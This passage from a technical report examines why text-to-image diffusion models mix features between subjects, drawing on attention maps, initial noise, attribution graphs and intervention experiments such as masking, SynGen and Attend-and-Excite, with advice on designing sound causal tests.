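The paper examines self-attention in an image of a crab and a frog. The researchers picked patches on the animals' eyes and legs, where the mixing was most visible, and found that they attended to the matching body parts of the other animal. Both animals had a crab's colour and limbs with a frog's toe pads, so features had travelled in both directions. In a version made with Layout Guidance, both had frog-like eyes and crab legs. The paper doesn't show self-attention maps for a crab and a frog that were generated correctly. Eyes may attend to eyes in those images too, so the pattern alone wouldn't explain the mixing.

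Subjects can also resemble each other in only one respect, such as texture. When the researchers generated a kitten, a puppy, a lizard and a fruit separately, the kitten's and puppy's queries overlapped in layers of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 positions, while the lizard's and fruit's overlapped only at 64 × 64. The lizard and fruit have little in common in meaning or shape, but their textures were surprisingly similar, and the outer, high-resolution layers of a U-Net mainly govern surface appearance. This suggests looking for a misplaced texture in the finest layers, and for a misplaced ear or muzzle in both the finest and the coarser layers.

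These are all illustrative cases. The paper doesn't measure how often similar queries lead to mixing, or whether closer queries make it more likely. Tang and colleagues' comparison of similar and dissimilar nouns was larger, but it didn't examine queries.

### Whether the word or the patch comes first

If a generated bear has a mouse's ears, the model may have taken them from the word "mouse", from the mouse's image patches, or from both. *SPDiffusion* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined such a bear in a Stable Diffusion XL image of a mouse and a bear playing chess. The cross-attention map for "mouse" covered both animals, and the self-attention map for the bear's ear showed that the ear's patches attended to the mouse's ear.

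They then masked "mouse" in the bear's region and regenerated the image from the same noise. The bear kept its own features, and its ear no longer drew on the mouse's ear. The mask acted only on cross-attention, so it must have changed self-attention indirectly. This suggests that the word "mouse" first makes the bear's patches mouse-like, their queries then match the mouse's ear, and self-attention brings in more of the mouse.

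The timing supports this reading. SPDiffusion finds the two regions by running the first 2 of 20 steps normally and saving the attention weights. It then starts again with the mask, but reuses the saved self-attention weights for those two steps to preserve the layout. During those steps, the bear's patches therefore draw on the same patches as before. If those early self-attention weights had been enough to cause the fault, masking the word shouldn't have prevented it.

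This is only one image, and it doesn't show how much self-attention contributed. The bear's ear may have stopped attending to the mouse's simply because it was now a bear's ear. Blocking attention between the ears without masking the word would test this, but Zhang and colleagues masked only words.

Another of their examples is better evidence for the role of the words. The prompt described a bear in a blue coat and a mouse in a red coat, but without a mask both animals looked like mice. When the researchers masked the bear's words in one region and the mouse's words in the other, the model produced a proper bear and a proper mouse. Swapping the masks made the animals change places, so in that image the words available to each region decided which animal formed there.

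A vision-language model rated how well images matched their prompts, from 0 to 100, using four images for each of 100 prompts with two clothed animals. SPDiffusion raised the average from 66.3 to 76.8. Magnet, the repair to the text vectors from the previous section, scored 63.7. The rating instructions describe 80 as a match with minor discrepancies, so many images probably still had faults after SPDiffusion separated the words. Some of these faults may come from self-attention, which would fit Dahary and colleagues' claim that both routes need blocking, but the ratings don't count mixed features separately.

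The balance may differ in newer models. In the joint-attention models that Ventura and colleagues studied, suppressing attention between image patches made little difference.

### The layout in the starting noise

The same prompt can give a clean image with one seed and a hybrid with another. The seed sets the starting noise, which makes objects more likely to appear in some positions than in others.

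In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 25 single-object prompts to generate images from 20,000 noise samples. For nearly 10 percent of the samples, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place for all five prompts that asked for one. The researchers attribute this to "trigger patches", areas of the noise where objects tend to form. When they copied the strongest of these into other noise, an object appeared at the new position 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a randomly chosen patch. The same area could produce a baseball glove or a bear depending on the prompt, so the noise influenced an object's position but not its identity.

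They also asked for an object "on the right side", using noise that favoured either the right or the left:

| Noise favours | Object on the right (%) | Object on the left (%) | Objects on both sides (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 23.9 |
| Left | 35.0 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 |

When the prompt and the noise conflicted, the object's position followed each about equally often. In a larger test, choosing noise that suited the prompt raised the share of correctly placed objects from 57.08 to 83.64 percent. These experiments measure where single objects appear, and Ban and colleagues say they haven't thoroughly explored noise with several trigger patches. Noise with only one good place for an object would probably cause trouble for a prompt with two subjects, because both nouns would compete for that place.

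Seeds also affect how many objects appear. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects and generated 480 images with each of five seeds. The best seed produced four objects in 41.0 percent of images and the worst in 28.3 percent. On new object categories, the same two seeds scored 38.3 and 17.5 percent. Images from seeds that crowded objects into small areas were often missing some of them.

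The researchers then ranked 100 seeds and used the best three for each number of objects. Average accuracy for two to six objects rose from 37.5 to 43.0 percent. Accuracy for three objects rose from 43.3 to 62.5 percent, but for two objects it fell slightly, from 75.0 to 73.3 percent. Seeds that improve counting may therefore do little for a prompt with one cat and one dog, and the study didn't measure concept mixing. *Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models* also treats the noise as a source of counting errors, but adjusts it to suit the requested number instead of searching for a good seed.

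*Be Decisive* (Dahary, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a sequel to *Be Yourself*, shows the link to mixing more clearly. Bounded Attention needs a box for each subject, and *Be Yourself* noted that it works well only when the boxes suit the seed. Otherwise, it forces subjects into places where they wouldn't have formed from the noise. *Be Decisive* instead takes the layout from the noise. A small network, trained on about 1,500 generated images, predicts which positions will end up in the same subject. The new method uses these predictions to group the positions, assigns each group to a subject, and updates the groups as the picture forms.

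A poor match between regions and bodies can mix two animals, as happened in one failed image of a parrot and two doves. The researchers had switched off the part of their method that keeps the regions steady from step to step. One dove formed where three regions met. Its lower body was at first in the parrot's region, and it ended up with a parrot-like tail. The attention mask was on throughout, but it was applied to the wrong area. An imposed box could cause the same mixing if its edge cut through a body that was already forming.

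To compare the two sources of layout, the researchers asked for a ferret, a squirrel and a crow with seeds 0 to 6. Four of the seven images were correct when a language model wrote the boxes for Bounded Attention, and all seven were correct when the layouts came from the noise. Unmodified Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX got none right, and many of the failed images combined features of several animals. The difference between four and seven correct images is suggestive at best, since the test used one prompt and the sequel also changed how the method adjusts the latent.

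The user study was larger, with 25 prompts that each named three or four similar animals and 192 responses from 32 people. For each prompt, participants saw five images from the new method and five from another, and selected the ones that were realistic and matched the prompt. The new method produced 74 percent of the selected images when compared with unmodified Stable Diffusion XL, and 87 percent when compared with Bounded Attention using boxes from a language model. Imposing boxes therefore did worse in this comparison than using none. That fits the idea that a layout in conflict with the noise does harm, but participants may also have rejected those images because their arrangements looked unnatural and grid-like.

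### Tracing a single patch

In the example of a dog with a cat's ears, we can check for exchange between the two animals by saving the self-attention weights for a patch on one ear at several layers and steps. On a 64 × 64 grid, the full self-attention matrix has almost 17 million weights per head, but the row for one patch has only 4,096. When laid out as a grid, that row shows where in the image the patch gets its information.

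List the patches with the largest weights, then outline the dog and the cat and add up the weights inside each outline. The totals need something to be compared with, as these invented numbers show:

| Patch | Weight on the dog | Weight on the cat | Weight on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear of the mixed dog | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Back of the same dog | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ear of a normal dog, same prompt, another seed | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

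The mixed ear draws on the cat much more than the dog's back does, but only 0.05 more than a normal dog's ear does. Most of that weight is therefore ordinary attention between ears. Only the remaining 0.05 needs explaining, and telling whether it exceeds ordinary variation would require several normal images. If the cat is much larger in one image than in another, dividing the total weight on the cat by the number of cat patches makes the comparison fairer.

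It also helps to generate "a dog" and "a cat" separately and save the queries and keys at the same layers and steps. Comparing the full vectors, for example by the angle between them, keeps information that a two-dimensional plot loses. If the two animals' ears already have similar queries and keys when drawn alone, as the hamster and squirrel may have, the pair is at risk whenever the animals share an image. If they become similar only when drawn together, the early steps of the joint image are the ones to examine. Saving the ear's weight on the word "cat" at the same steps can show whether the word or the cat's patches became important first. As with the word maps, late steps can't show which came first.

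Repeating these checks across seeds helps to isolate the effect of the initial noise. If nearly every seed gives the dog a cat's ears, the cause is more likely to be a resemblance between the two concepts or a fault in the text vectors. If only a few do, the layouts those seeds tend to produce are worth examining.

*InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures this in only one denoising step. For each noun, it takes the self-attention map of the patch that gives the noun the most attention. It then compares the two nouns' maps using the soft-overlap formula from *A-STAR*, which gives identical maps a score of 0.5.

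Each self-attention map sums to 1, so the score is half the weight that the maps share. Guo and colleagues reject noise that scores above 0.3, meaning the two patches share more than 60 percent of their weight. In their example of an apple and a pear, the maps overlapped heavily and the picture combined the two fruits. They chose the threshold empirically for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it may not suit other models. If both nouns peak at the same patch, the score is always 0.5, so it helps to check where the peaks are.

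A low score doesn't guarantee an image without mixing either. *CoCoNO (2024)* found that noise optimised with InitNO could still produce mixing when the cross-attention for one noun fell on the region that self-attention had formed for another subject. Both the cross-attention and self-attention maps therefore need checking for each seed.

### A route through sound

In models that generate video and sound together, image regions can also influence each other through the sound. Polaczek and colleagues studied LTX-2, in which picture and sound attend to each other and both attend to the prompt. When they asked for a silent pirate with a talking parrot on his shoulder, the pirate took on parrot-like features and did the talking. They multiplied the attention weights from picture to sound by those from sound back to picture, and found that this path led from the parrot's patches mostly to the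 pirate's. Correcting only the attention to text restored the pirate's appearance but left him speaking, while correcting only the attention between picture and sound made the parrot talk but left the pirate looking like a parrot. Correcting both fixed this example, but across all the prompts an automatic score for matching sounds to the right source rose only from 0.1216 to 0.1349. The benefit was clearer in human ratings of visual mixing, where people preferred the fully corrected videos in 82.9 percent of decided comparisons, pooled across all the alternatives tested.

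## Testing the suspected cause by intervention

Suppose a model draws a dog with a cat's ears, and the early attention maps put a lot of weight for "cat" on those ears. The word may have caused them, but the dog might have had the same ears without it. To test this, researchers can change one internal quantity, such as that weight, while keeping the seed and prompt fixed, and check whether the ears change. Researchers have intervened in this way on whole attention maps, the connections between chosen tokens, the content that words deliver and single features inside the network. Narrower changes can locate the source of a fault more precisely.

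### Weights and contributions

An attention map leaves out the values, which hold the content, as *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. A small weight can therefore deliver more than a large one. Suppose a patch on the dog's ear gives "dog" a weight of 0.4 and "cat" a weight of 0.2. As before, two invented numbers describe each value, one for cat features and one for dog features:

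| Word | Weight | Value | Contribution to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| "cat" | 0.2 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) |

The attention map for "dog" is twice as bright as the map for "cat" at this patch, but "cat" contributes one and a half times as much to the patch as "dog" does.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales before drawing the map. *Order in the Court* (2021), a study of explanation methods for language models, credits a correction of this kind to Kobayashi and colleagues. The corrected map is still incomplete, because another head may add features that cancel the cat's, and later layers may amplify the cat features or not use them. A map from a single layer can't show which of these happened.

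### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers have argued over the same problem. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. One network judged a film review negative and gave the word "waste" a large attention weight, so that word seemed to be the reason for the judgment. Jain and Wallace then constructed a very different set of weights, which favoured words such as "was", and the network's output stayed the same.

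They also compared each word's attention weight with another measure of its importance, the gradient of the output with respect to that word. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the data, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The main network's correlations were probably lower because it first processed the whole text in both directions, so the vector at "waste" already contained information from other words. CLIP's end token and the text vectors inside FLUX also contain information from other words, so attention to them is similarly hard to attribute to a single word.

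Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as if it could vary freely, so the trained network might never produce the substitute weights. They also argued that a set of weights can explain an answer without being the only set that produces it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which reviews the dispute, associates them with the phrase "an explanation, not the explanation".

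Neither paper dealt with image generation, but both arguments apply to it. The weight on "cat" enters the calculation of the dog's ear, but Jain and Wallace's results are a reason to check whether the finished ear depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to the check itself. If a hand-set weight puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, a strange picture may be weak evidence of how the original fault arose.

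### Keeping the maps while the words change

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* uses a broad intervention. It generates an image from an edited prompt with the original image's seed and attention maps, but takes the values from the new words. If the subject changes and the composition stays the same, the maps must control much of the layout and the values much of the content.

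The division isn't clean, because maps also constrain shape. When the saved maps stay in place for the whole run, a bicycle that replaces a car has to fit the car's outline. The method can also multiply one word's weights to strengthen or weaken that word's effect. For the dog with a cat's ears, weakening "cat" only inside the dog's outline would be a more informative test than weakening it over the whole picture, which might remove the cat.

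Tang and colleagues used this method when they changed only the adjective for the rusty shovel, and the shed changed too. The background also changed with the adjective in two other prompts. The ground was rugged under a "bumpy" ball, flatter under a "smooth" one, and it had blades of grass under a "spiky" one. The street behind a car took on a tint of the car's colour. They suggest that one could measure the extra green behind a green car, but they present only the pictures as evidence.

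Since the cross-attention weights were the same, the differences in the shed must have come from the changed text vectors. Two images can therefore have identical maps and different faults. The weights could still have contributed, because the frozen map for "rusty" already covered the shed and so applied "wooden" there when the word changed. CLIP provides another route. The adjective comes before "shovel", "shed" and the end token, so the causal mask allows it to affect all their vectors. Changing only the adjective's own vector, or restricting its frozen map to the shovel, would separate the two routes.

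### Cutting attention between chosen tokens

An attention knockout uses a mask to stop one group of tokens from attending to another. SPDiffusion, for example, stopped patches in the bear's region from attending to "mouse". In a joint-attention model, the mask can also stop two groups of image patches from attending to each other, or stop a word from attending to the image.

In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) used knockouts on FLUX.2, a joint-attention model that accepts a reference picture as well as a prompt. The tokens of the prompt, the reference and the new image form one sequence, so the reference's colour could reach the new image directly or through the text tokens. The prompts never named the property under study. Some asked for an object in the colour of a plain reference picture, and others asked for a cartoon character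 or a real person in a new scene.

Ge and colleagues cut one route at a time in every layer. In a separate experiment, they copied the text tokens' vectors from one run into another that had the same instruction but a different reference. A vision-language model judged the results, given here in percent:

| Intervention and outcome | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text can't attend to the reference: property lost | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
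| New image can't attend to the reference: property lost | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |
| All text vectors copied: property transferred | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Only padding vectors copied: property transferred | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the instruction's vectors copied: property transferred | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The knockouts test whether a route is needed, and the copying tests whether the text vectors alone are enough to carry a property. For colour and style, both experiments indicate that the text tokens carry the information, mostly in the padding. The contrast between columns further supports this, because if each cut merely damaged the image, both cuts should have harmed colour, style and identity in roughly the same proportions.

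The evidence on identity is more mixed than the paper's summary, which claims that identity bypasses the text tokens entirely. Blocking the text's attention to the reference destroyed identity in 45.6 percent of cases, even though copying text vectors almost never transferred it. The text may carry general traits that help preserve a likeness, or the blocking may have disturbed the image in some other way. Damage to a feature after a knockout therefore does not prove that the blocked route carried that feature.

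Another test supports the account of colour and style. Ge and colleagues stopped the new image from attending to the reference in the early layers, then removed the reference from the calculation. The new image still had the reference's style if they removed the reference after the 8th of the blocks with separate text and image weights, and still had its colour if they did so after the 10th of the later, shared-weight blocks. When they removed it earlier, these properties were missing. By those points, the text tokens evidently held enough information to supply each property without the reference.

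These results affect how to test for mixing between two subjects in a prompt, although they don't measure it. If padding can carry colour from a reference picture, it may also carry features from a cat's patches to a dog's. Cutting the dog's patches off from the word "cat" and from the cat's patches would not block that route. Ge and colleagues also think that their imperfect success rates point to backup routes. A model with backup routes can keep a fault even after losing the route that normally produces it, so a knockout that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that repairs the dog.

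### Editing what a word delivers

Knockouts change which tokens a patch draws on. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed what the patch receives from them. In each cross-attention head, one matrix turns a text vector into a value and another turns the result into image features. Multiplied together, they form a single matrix that leads from text to image, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate components:

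W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the text vectors that the component responds to, the matching v is the direction it adds to the image features, and σ is its strength. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues compared "a mountain" with "a mountain in Van Gogh style", averaging each prompt's text vectors first:

score of component i = σᵢ × (match of uᵢ with the style prompt − match of uᵢ with the plain prompt)

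If a component has a strength of 2 and the two matches are 0.6 and 0.1, its score is 1. The researchers ranked the components of all heads by the absolute value of their scores and multiplied the top ones by a chosen factor. A factor of zero removes them, and a factor above 1 amplifies them.

Most of the measurements concern keeping nudity out of images made from prompts designed to produce it. On one set of such prompts, removing the top 20 percent of components in Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the share of images with nudity from 69.76 to 18.54 percent. On a harder set, the share fell from 97.89 to 41.05 percent. Removing more than 30 percent of components could degrade the whole picture. Bae and colleagues don't report removing an equal number of unrelated components, so a general weakening of the prompt could account for part of the drop, though images for ordinary captions still matched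 their text about as well as with competing methods.

These results show that the content passing through cross-attention affects whether a concept appears. The attention weights may also have played a part, because the edited content changes the image features from which the next layer computes its queries. The method would be harder to apply to a cat and a dog, because Van Gogh's and Monet's styles shared some components and two furry animals probably share more. An edit to the matrix also acts on every patch, so removing the cat's components could spoil the cat as well as change the dog's ears. Restricting the edit to patches inside the dog's outline would make the method a test of leakage.

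### Following features with DifFRACT

*DifFRACT* traces how one internal feature builds up from earlier ones, mainly in the fast, four-step version of FLUX. After joint attention, each early block passes every token separately through a small network called an MLP, with one for text and another for image patches. The researchers trained a substitute, called a transcoder, for each MLP in the first 16 blocks. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using 49,152 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to recognizable things, such as red areas of the image or the word "dog".

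To explain why a feature became active, the researchers pick one feature at one patch, layer and step. They hold the attention weights at the values from that run, along with the scaling factors in the normalization layers, and add back the transcoders' errors so that the output doesn't change. The feature's input is then a plain sum:

input to the feature = constant + sum over sources of (activation of the source × strength of its path to the feature)

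For inputs and errors, the vectors themselves replace the activation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "red" feature on a stop sign receives 5 from the words "stop sign", −2 from the word "white", and 1 from earlier image features. With a constant of 0, the total is 4. Features are active only when their input is positive, so this one is active. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −1 and the feature would be inactive. Repeating the calculation for the most important sources gives an attribution graph, a network of features with a number on each link.

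Holding attention fixed makes the sum exact. The resulting graph can show that cat features reached a dog's patch through attention, but it can't explain why the patch attended to the cat. The graphs also leave much unexplained in the parts of the model they cover. For features in the image patches, identified features account for 46 percent of the total in the simplified graph, and errors account for 30 percent. The graphs cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

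#### When the words matter

The researchers computed graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. On average, sources among the text tokens supplied 89.9 percent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 percent at the last. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the image is only noise at the start. By the last step, the image patches already contain what the words contributed earlier, so the low figure doesn't mean that the prompt had little effect on the picture.

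An intervention confirmed the timing. Reversing and amplifying the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 images, while the same change in the last two steps removed it from none. The slower version of FLUX showed a similar shift from text to image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, image sources supplied only 63.9 percent at the last of the matched steps, so the words' direct influence lasted longer. If a cat's ears come from leakage through the words, changing the text early in the run is most likely to prevent them.

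In one graph, a text feature that responds to "dog" had many negative links to cat features, which suggests that the model actively suppresses cat features when it draws a dog. Reversing this text feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 36.1 percent of images. The researchers acknowledge that the strengths differed as well as the features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the text feature's effect. Still, a dog could in principle get cat features because this suppression failed, even if the weight on "cat" was normal.

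#### A red trace in a blue cup

The appendix on colour leakage uses the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup". In the graph for a feature that responds to blue areas, the sources included a few text features for red, with contributions between a tenth and a hundredth of the dominant ones. To test them, the researchers multiplied the red features' activations by 100, and the cup turned red with three of five seeds. With the other two seeds, the red features weren't in the graph for blue, and amplifying them coloured the background instead.

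A repeat of the test used 16 prompts, each with a red and a blue object, and five seeds per prompt. With the red features at 30 times their activation, the blue object turned red in 25 percent of images and the surroundings in 62.5 percent. At 100 times, one annotator counted red objects in 20 percent of images, while a vision-language model labelling the same images counted them in 32.5 percent.

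The paper calls the causal direction clear, but the experiment shows only that amplifying these features far above their normal strength can redden the cup. The cup in the original picture was blue, so the trace of red was leakage without concept mixing. To test whether such traces cause real faults, one would start with images where the cup came out red without intervention, switch the traces off and check whether the cup turned blue. It would also help to amplify red features that aren't in the graph, because if they reddened the cup as often, the graph would have added nothing to the diagnosis.

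### Leakage or a learned colour

Red can also appear where no other subject could have supplied it. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one, even though the prompt contains no red object and no word for red. The model has learned a prior, an expectation from its training images that stop signs are red. In the graph, red features attached to the words "stop sign" strengthen the image's red feature and features for "white" weaken it, but the red features have the larger effect. By this report's definition, this isn't leakage, because the information belongs to the subject that receives it.

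The researchers tried to overcome such priors by multiplying the activation of the image's red feature by −80. This reverses its effect instead of just removing it. They then added three companion features, chosen by different rules, and tested eight prompts with 30 seeds each. The prompts included the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate. One annotator, who didn't know which intervention had produced each image, labelled the results. The figures are percentages of images over all eight prompts:

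| Features changed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt's tokens | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Red feature and the three that best set the prompt apart from a neutral one | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Red feature and the three most often active with it (co-activation) | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
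| Red feature and three from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The features chosen using the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1 percent of images, up from 36.2 percent, so the associations between an object's name and red are a plausible part of the cause. But features chosen by co-activation, which doesn't use the graph, reached 76.7 percent. The difference, about 13 images out of 240, isn't statistically significant, so changing the colour doesn't confirm the particular path in the graph.

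The graph set destroyed fewer objects than co-activation did. The difference was 7.9 percentage points when the annotator judged the images and 2.5, which was not significant, when the vision-language model did. The graph set destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, but in only about three of the other 210 images. Red may be so central to how the model represents a strawberry that suppressing red removes the fruit.

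The graph had a bigger advantage on the other models tested. Among images that showed the prior at baseline, it corrected 81.9 percent on the slower version of FLUX, compared with 62.7 percent for co-activation, and 65.7 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41.4 percent. Only the vision-language model judged those images.

A simpler check can often separate a prior from leakage without access to the network. It compares how often the fault appears, over many seeds, when the affected subject is generated alone and when the suspected source is also in the prompt. If a blue cup comes out red in 2 of 50 images alone and in 15 of 50 beside a red apple, the apple's presence matters. If a white stop sign comes out red in 40 of 50 images either way, the prior is enough to explain it. Similarly, pointed ears on a dog beside a cat may not come from the cat, since many dogs have them.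 Changing the prompt also changes the composition, so only the rates can be compared, not individual pairs of images.

### What a sound test needs

The original and changed runs should share a seed, and if the sampler adds fresh noise during generation, both runs also need the same noise at each step. Otherwise the ears may change by chance. Establishing more than a single case takes many seeds and many prompts. In a demonstration by Prakash and colleagues, an intervention meant to add spectacles worked best in the early part of the U-Net for a picture of Simba but in the late part for a picture of Jack Sparrow, so testing only one picture would not have shown that the best location varies.

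A control intervention shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. In *DifFRACT*'s study of reflections in water, suppressing the feature ranked highest in the graph removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images, while suppressing two low-ranked features from the same layer by the same factor left all 85 unchanged. But the same factor can change activations by different amounts: multiplying by −30 shifts an activation of 5 by 155, but an activation of 0.1 by only 3.1. A stricter control would match the size of the shift. In a knockout of "cat" in the dog's region, the control could be to knock out another word with a similar total weight in the same patches.

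The result of an intervention also depends on its strength. In another experiment, *DifFRACT* tried to move a red object to the right by raising a feature for "right" and reversing one for "left". At a factor of 3, the composition stayed the same in almost every image. At 10, the object was on the right in 85 percent of images, and at 30, 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition. Testing only the highest strength would have changed the images without showing whether these features control position.

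The person who labels the images shouldn't know which intervention produced them, and the categories should be fixed in advance, with separate ones for a missing or ruined subject. The result can also depend on who does the labelling. When *DifFRACT* suppressed the features that link a bat to baseball, three annotators judged by majority vote that the object kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5 percent of images. A vision-language model's labels gave only 37.5 percent, because it still labelled many of the plain sticks as baseball bats.

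Choosing the features on one set of images and testing them on another also helps. *DifFRACT* looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find its case studies, so they don't show how often the method works. Its comparison of colour priors is more credible because it fixed the graph's three features beforehand and added five new prompts.

For the dog with a cat's ears, suppose 60 seeds give the fault. If masking "cat" in the dog's region repairs 40 of them and an equally large control repairs 10, the mask is responsible for roughly 30 repairs beyond what disturbance alone would produce. The possible outcomes support different conclusions:

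| Change | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mask "cat" on the dog, in faulty images | Repairs many more than the control | The word's route to those patches contributed to the fault |
| Mask "cat" on the dog, in faulty images | Repairs about as many as the control | The disturbance may explain the repairs |
| Mask "cat" on the dog, in faulty images | Repairs almost none | The fault doesn't depend on this route alone, though another may have taken over |
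| Raise the weight on "cat" on the dog, in clean images | Cat's ears appear more often than with the control | The route can produce the fault, but may not have done so in the faulty images |

If the mask repairs almost nothing, the next test is to block the cat's patches as well. If the ears become normal only when both routes are blocked, either one alone was enough to sustain the fault, and testing them one at a time would have wrongly ruled out both.

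## Separating subjects in U-Net models

The two main ways to separate subjects in a U-Net model are masking attention and adjusting the noisy latent, the grid of numbers that the model is denoising. If masking "cat" in the dog's region gives the dog normal ears, the test has also fixed the image. The second method leaves the attention calculation unchanged and adjusts the latent so that the words' attention maps improve. Both methods usually work on a trained model without retraining.

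Latent adjustment needs only the prompt, and suits images in which a subject is missing or a colour has landed on the wrong object. Masking also requires the location of each subject, and suits images in which two similar subjects both appear but their features mix. Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024 and were tested on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their scores show how each change affected those models, but are weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

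### Strengthening the weakest subject

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, set out to repair neglect. At each step, their program runs the network once and averages the cross-attention maps from the layers with 16 × 16 positions. It drops the start token, applies a softmax to the remaining tokens and smooths each map by blending every patch with its neighbours. Without smoothing, a single bright patch could satisfy the method, even if it were only a silhouette resembling part of an animal. The loss then depends on the subject with the lowest peak:

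loss = the largest value, over all subjects, of (1 − peak of the subject's map)

new latent = latent − α × (gradient of the loss with respect to the latent)

Suppose the map for "cat" peaks at 0.7 and the map for "dog" at 0.2. Their terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so the loss is the larger, 0.8. The update changes the latent, by an amount that depends on α, so that some patch attends more to "dog". The network then denoises the adjusted latent. If "cat" is the weaker word at the next step, the update strengthens it instead.

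The updates stop after 25 of the 50 steps, because later steps don't move objects. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the program repeats the update until every subject's peak reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. A patch's weights add up to 1, so two words can't both reach 0.8 at the same patch, and the last threshold forces their peaks onto different patches. But the loss doesn't limit overlap away from the peaks, so the map for "cat" can peak on the cat and still cover the dog's ears.

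Chefer and colleagues showed 65 people images from four methods and asked which best reflected the prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 90.70 percent of the votes for prompts with two animals, compared with 2.32 percent for unmodified Stable Diffusion. For prompts with an animal and a coloured object, it received 77.64 percent. Colours often matched the prompt better too, although the method's loss ignores adjectives. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, which has already added information about "blue" to its representation of "cat" in "a blue cat", so restoring the cat can also restore its colour.

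Researchers have kept using the method's loss after moving on from the model it was built on. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024), for example, uses the loss to keep subjects from going missing in generated 3D scenes.

### Matching adjectives to their nouns

SynGen, by Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, targets wrong attribute binding. A grammar parser finds each noun and its modifiers, such as "red" and "crown" in "a red crown and a golden strawberry". The loss has two parts:

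loss = (distance between each modifier's map and its noun's map) − (average distance between that pair's maps and the maps of unrelated words)

To compute the distance, SynGen rescales each map to add up to 1 and uses a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For example, in an image with only two patches, the map for "crown" might be (0.8, 0.2), the map for "strawberry" (0.2, 0.8) and the map for "red" (0.5, 0.5). The distance from "red" to each noun is then 0.21. Changing the map for "red" to (0.8, 0.2) reduces its distance to "crown" to 0 and raises its distance to "strawberry" to 0.83.

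Rassin and colleagues had people count errors in images from several methods. The table's simple prompts are 177 prompts that Chefer and colleagues had used, each with at least one coloured object. The 200 harder prompts have up to three modifiers per noun, such as "a blue furry spotted bird". The figures are percentages of all modifiers or of all subjects.

| Method | Misplaced modifiers, simple prompts | Missing subjects, simple prompts | Misplaced modifiers, harder prompts | Missing subjects, harder prompts |
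|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.57 | 20.56 | 30.44 | 26.22 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 63.81 | 1.41 | 31.64 | 10.77 |
| SynGen | 23.81 | 2.82 | 19.49 | 16.26 |

Attend-and-Excite nearly eliminated missing subjects on the simple prompts but hardly changed how often a modifier was applied to the wrong object. SynGen greatly reduced that error. The paper describes SynGen as on par with Attend-and-Excite for missing subjects, but on the harder prompts SynGen omitted about 50% more subjects than Attend-and-Excite did.

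Both parts of the loss, the push that separates unrelated words and the pull that draws modifiers towards their nouns, seem necessary. Raters compared four versions on 100 prompts. Most preferred the full loss on 27 prompts, the push alone on 3 and the pull alone on none, while 66 prompts had no majority choice. In the examples, dropping the push left more objects missing, and dropping the pull made boundaries blurrier, with a cat merged into a pillow in one image.

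None of this tests whether SynGen can separate a kitten from a puppy, because Rassin and colleagues excluded prompts with two animals and no modifiers. The exclusion follows from the formula. In "a cat and a dog", neither noun has a modifier, so there are no pairs to compare and SynGen does nothing.

### Reducing overlap and preventing fading

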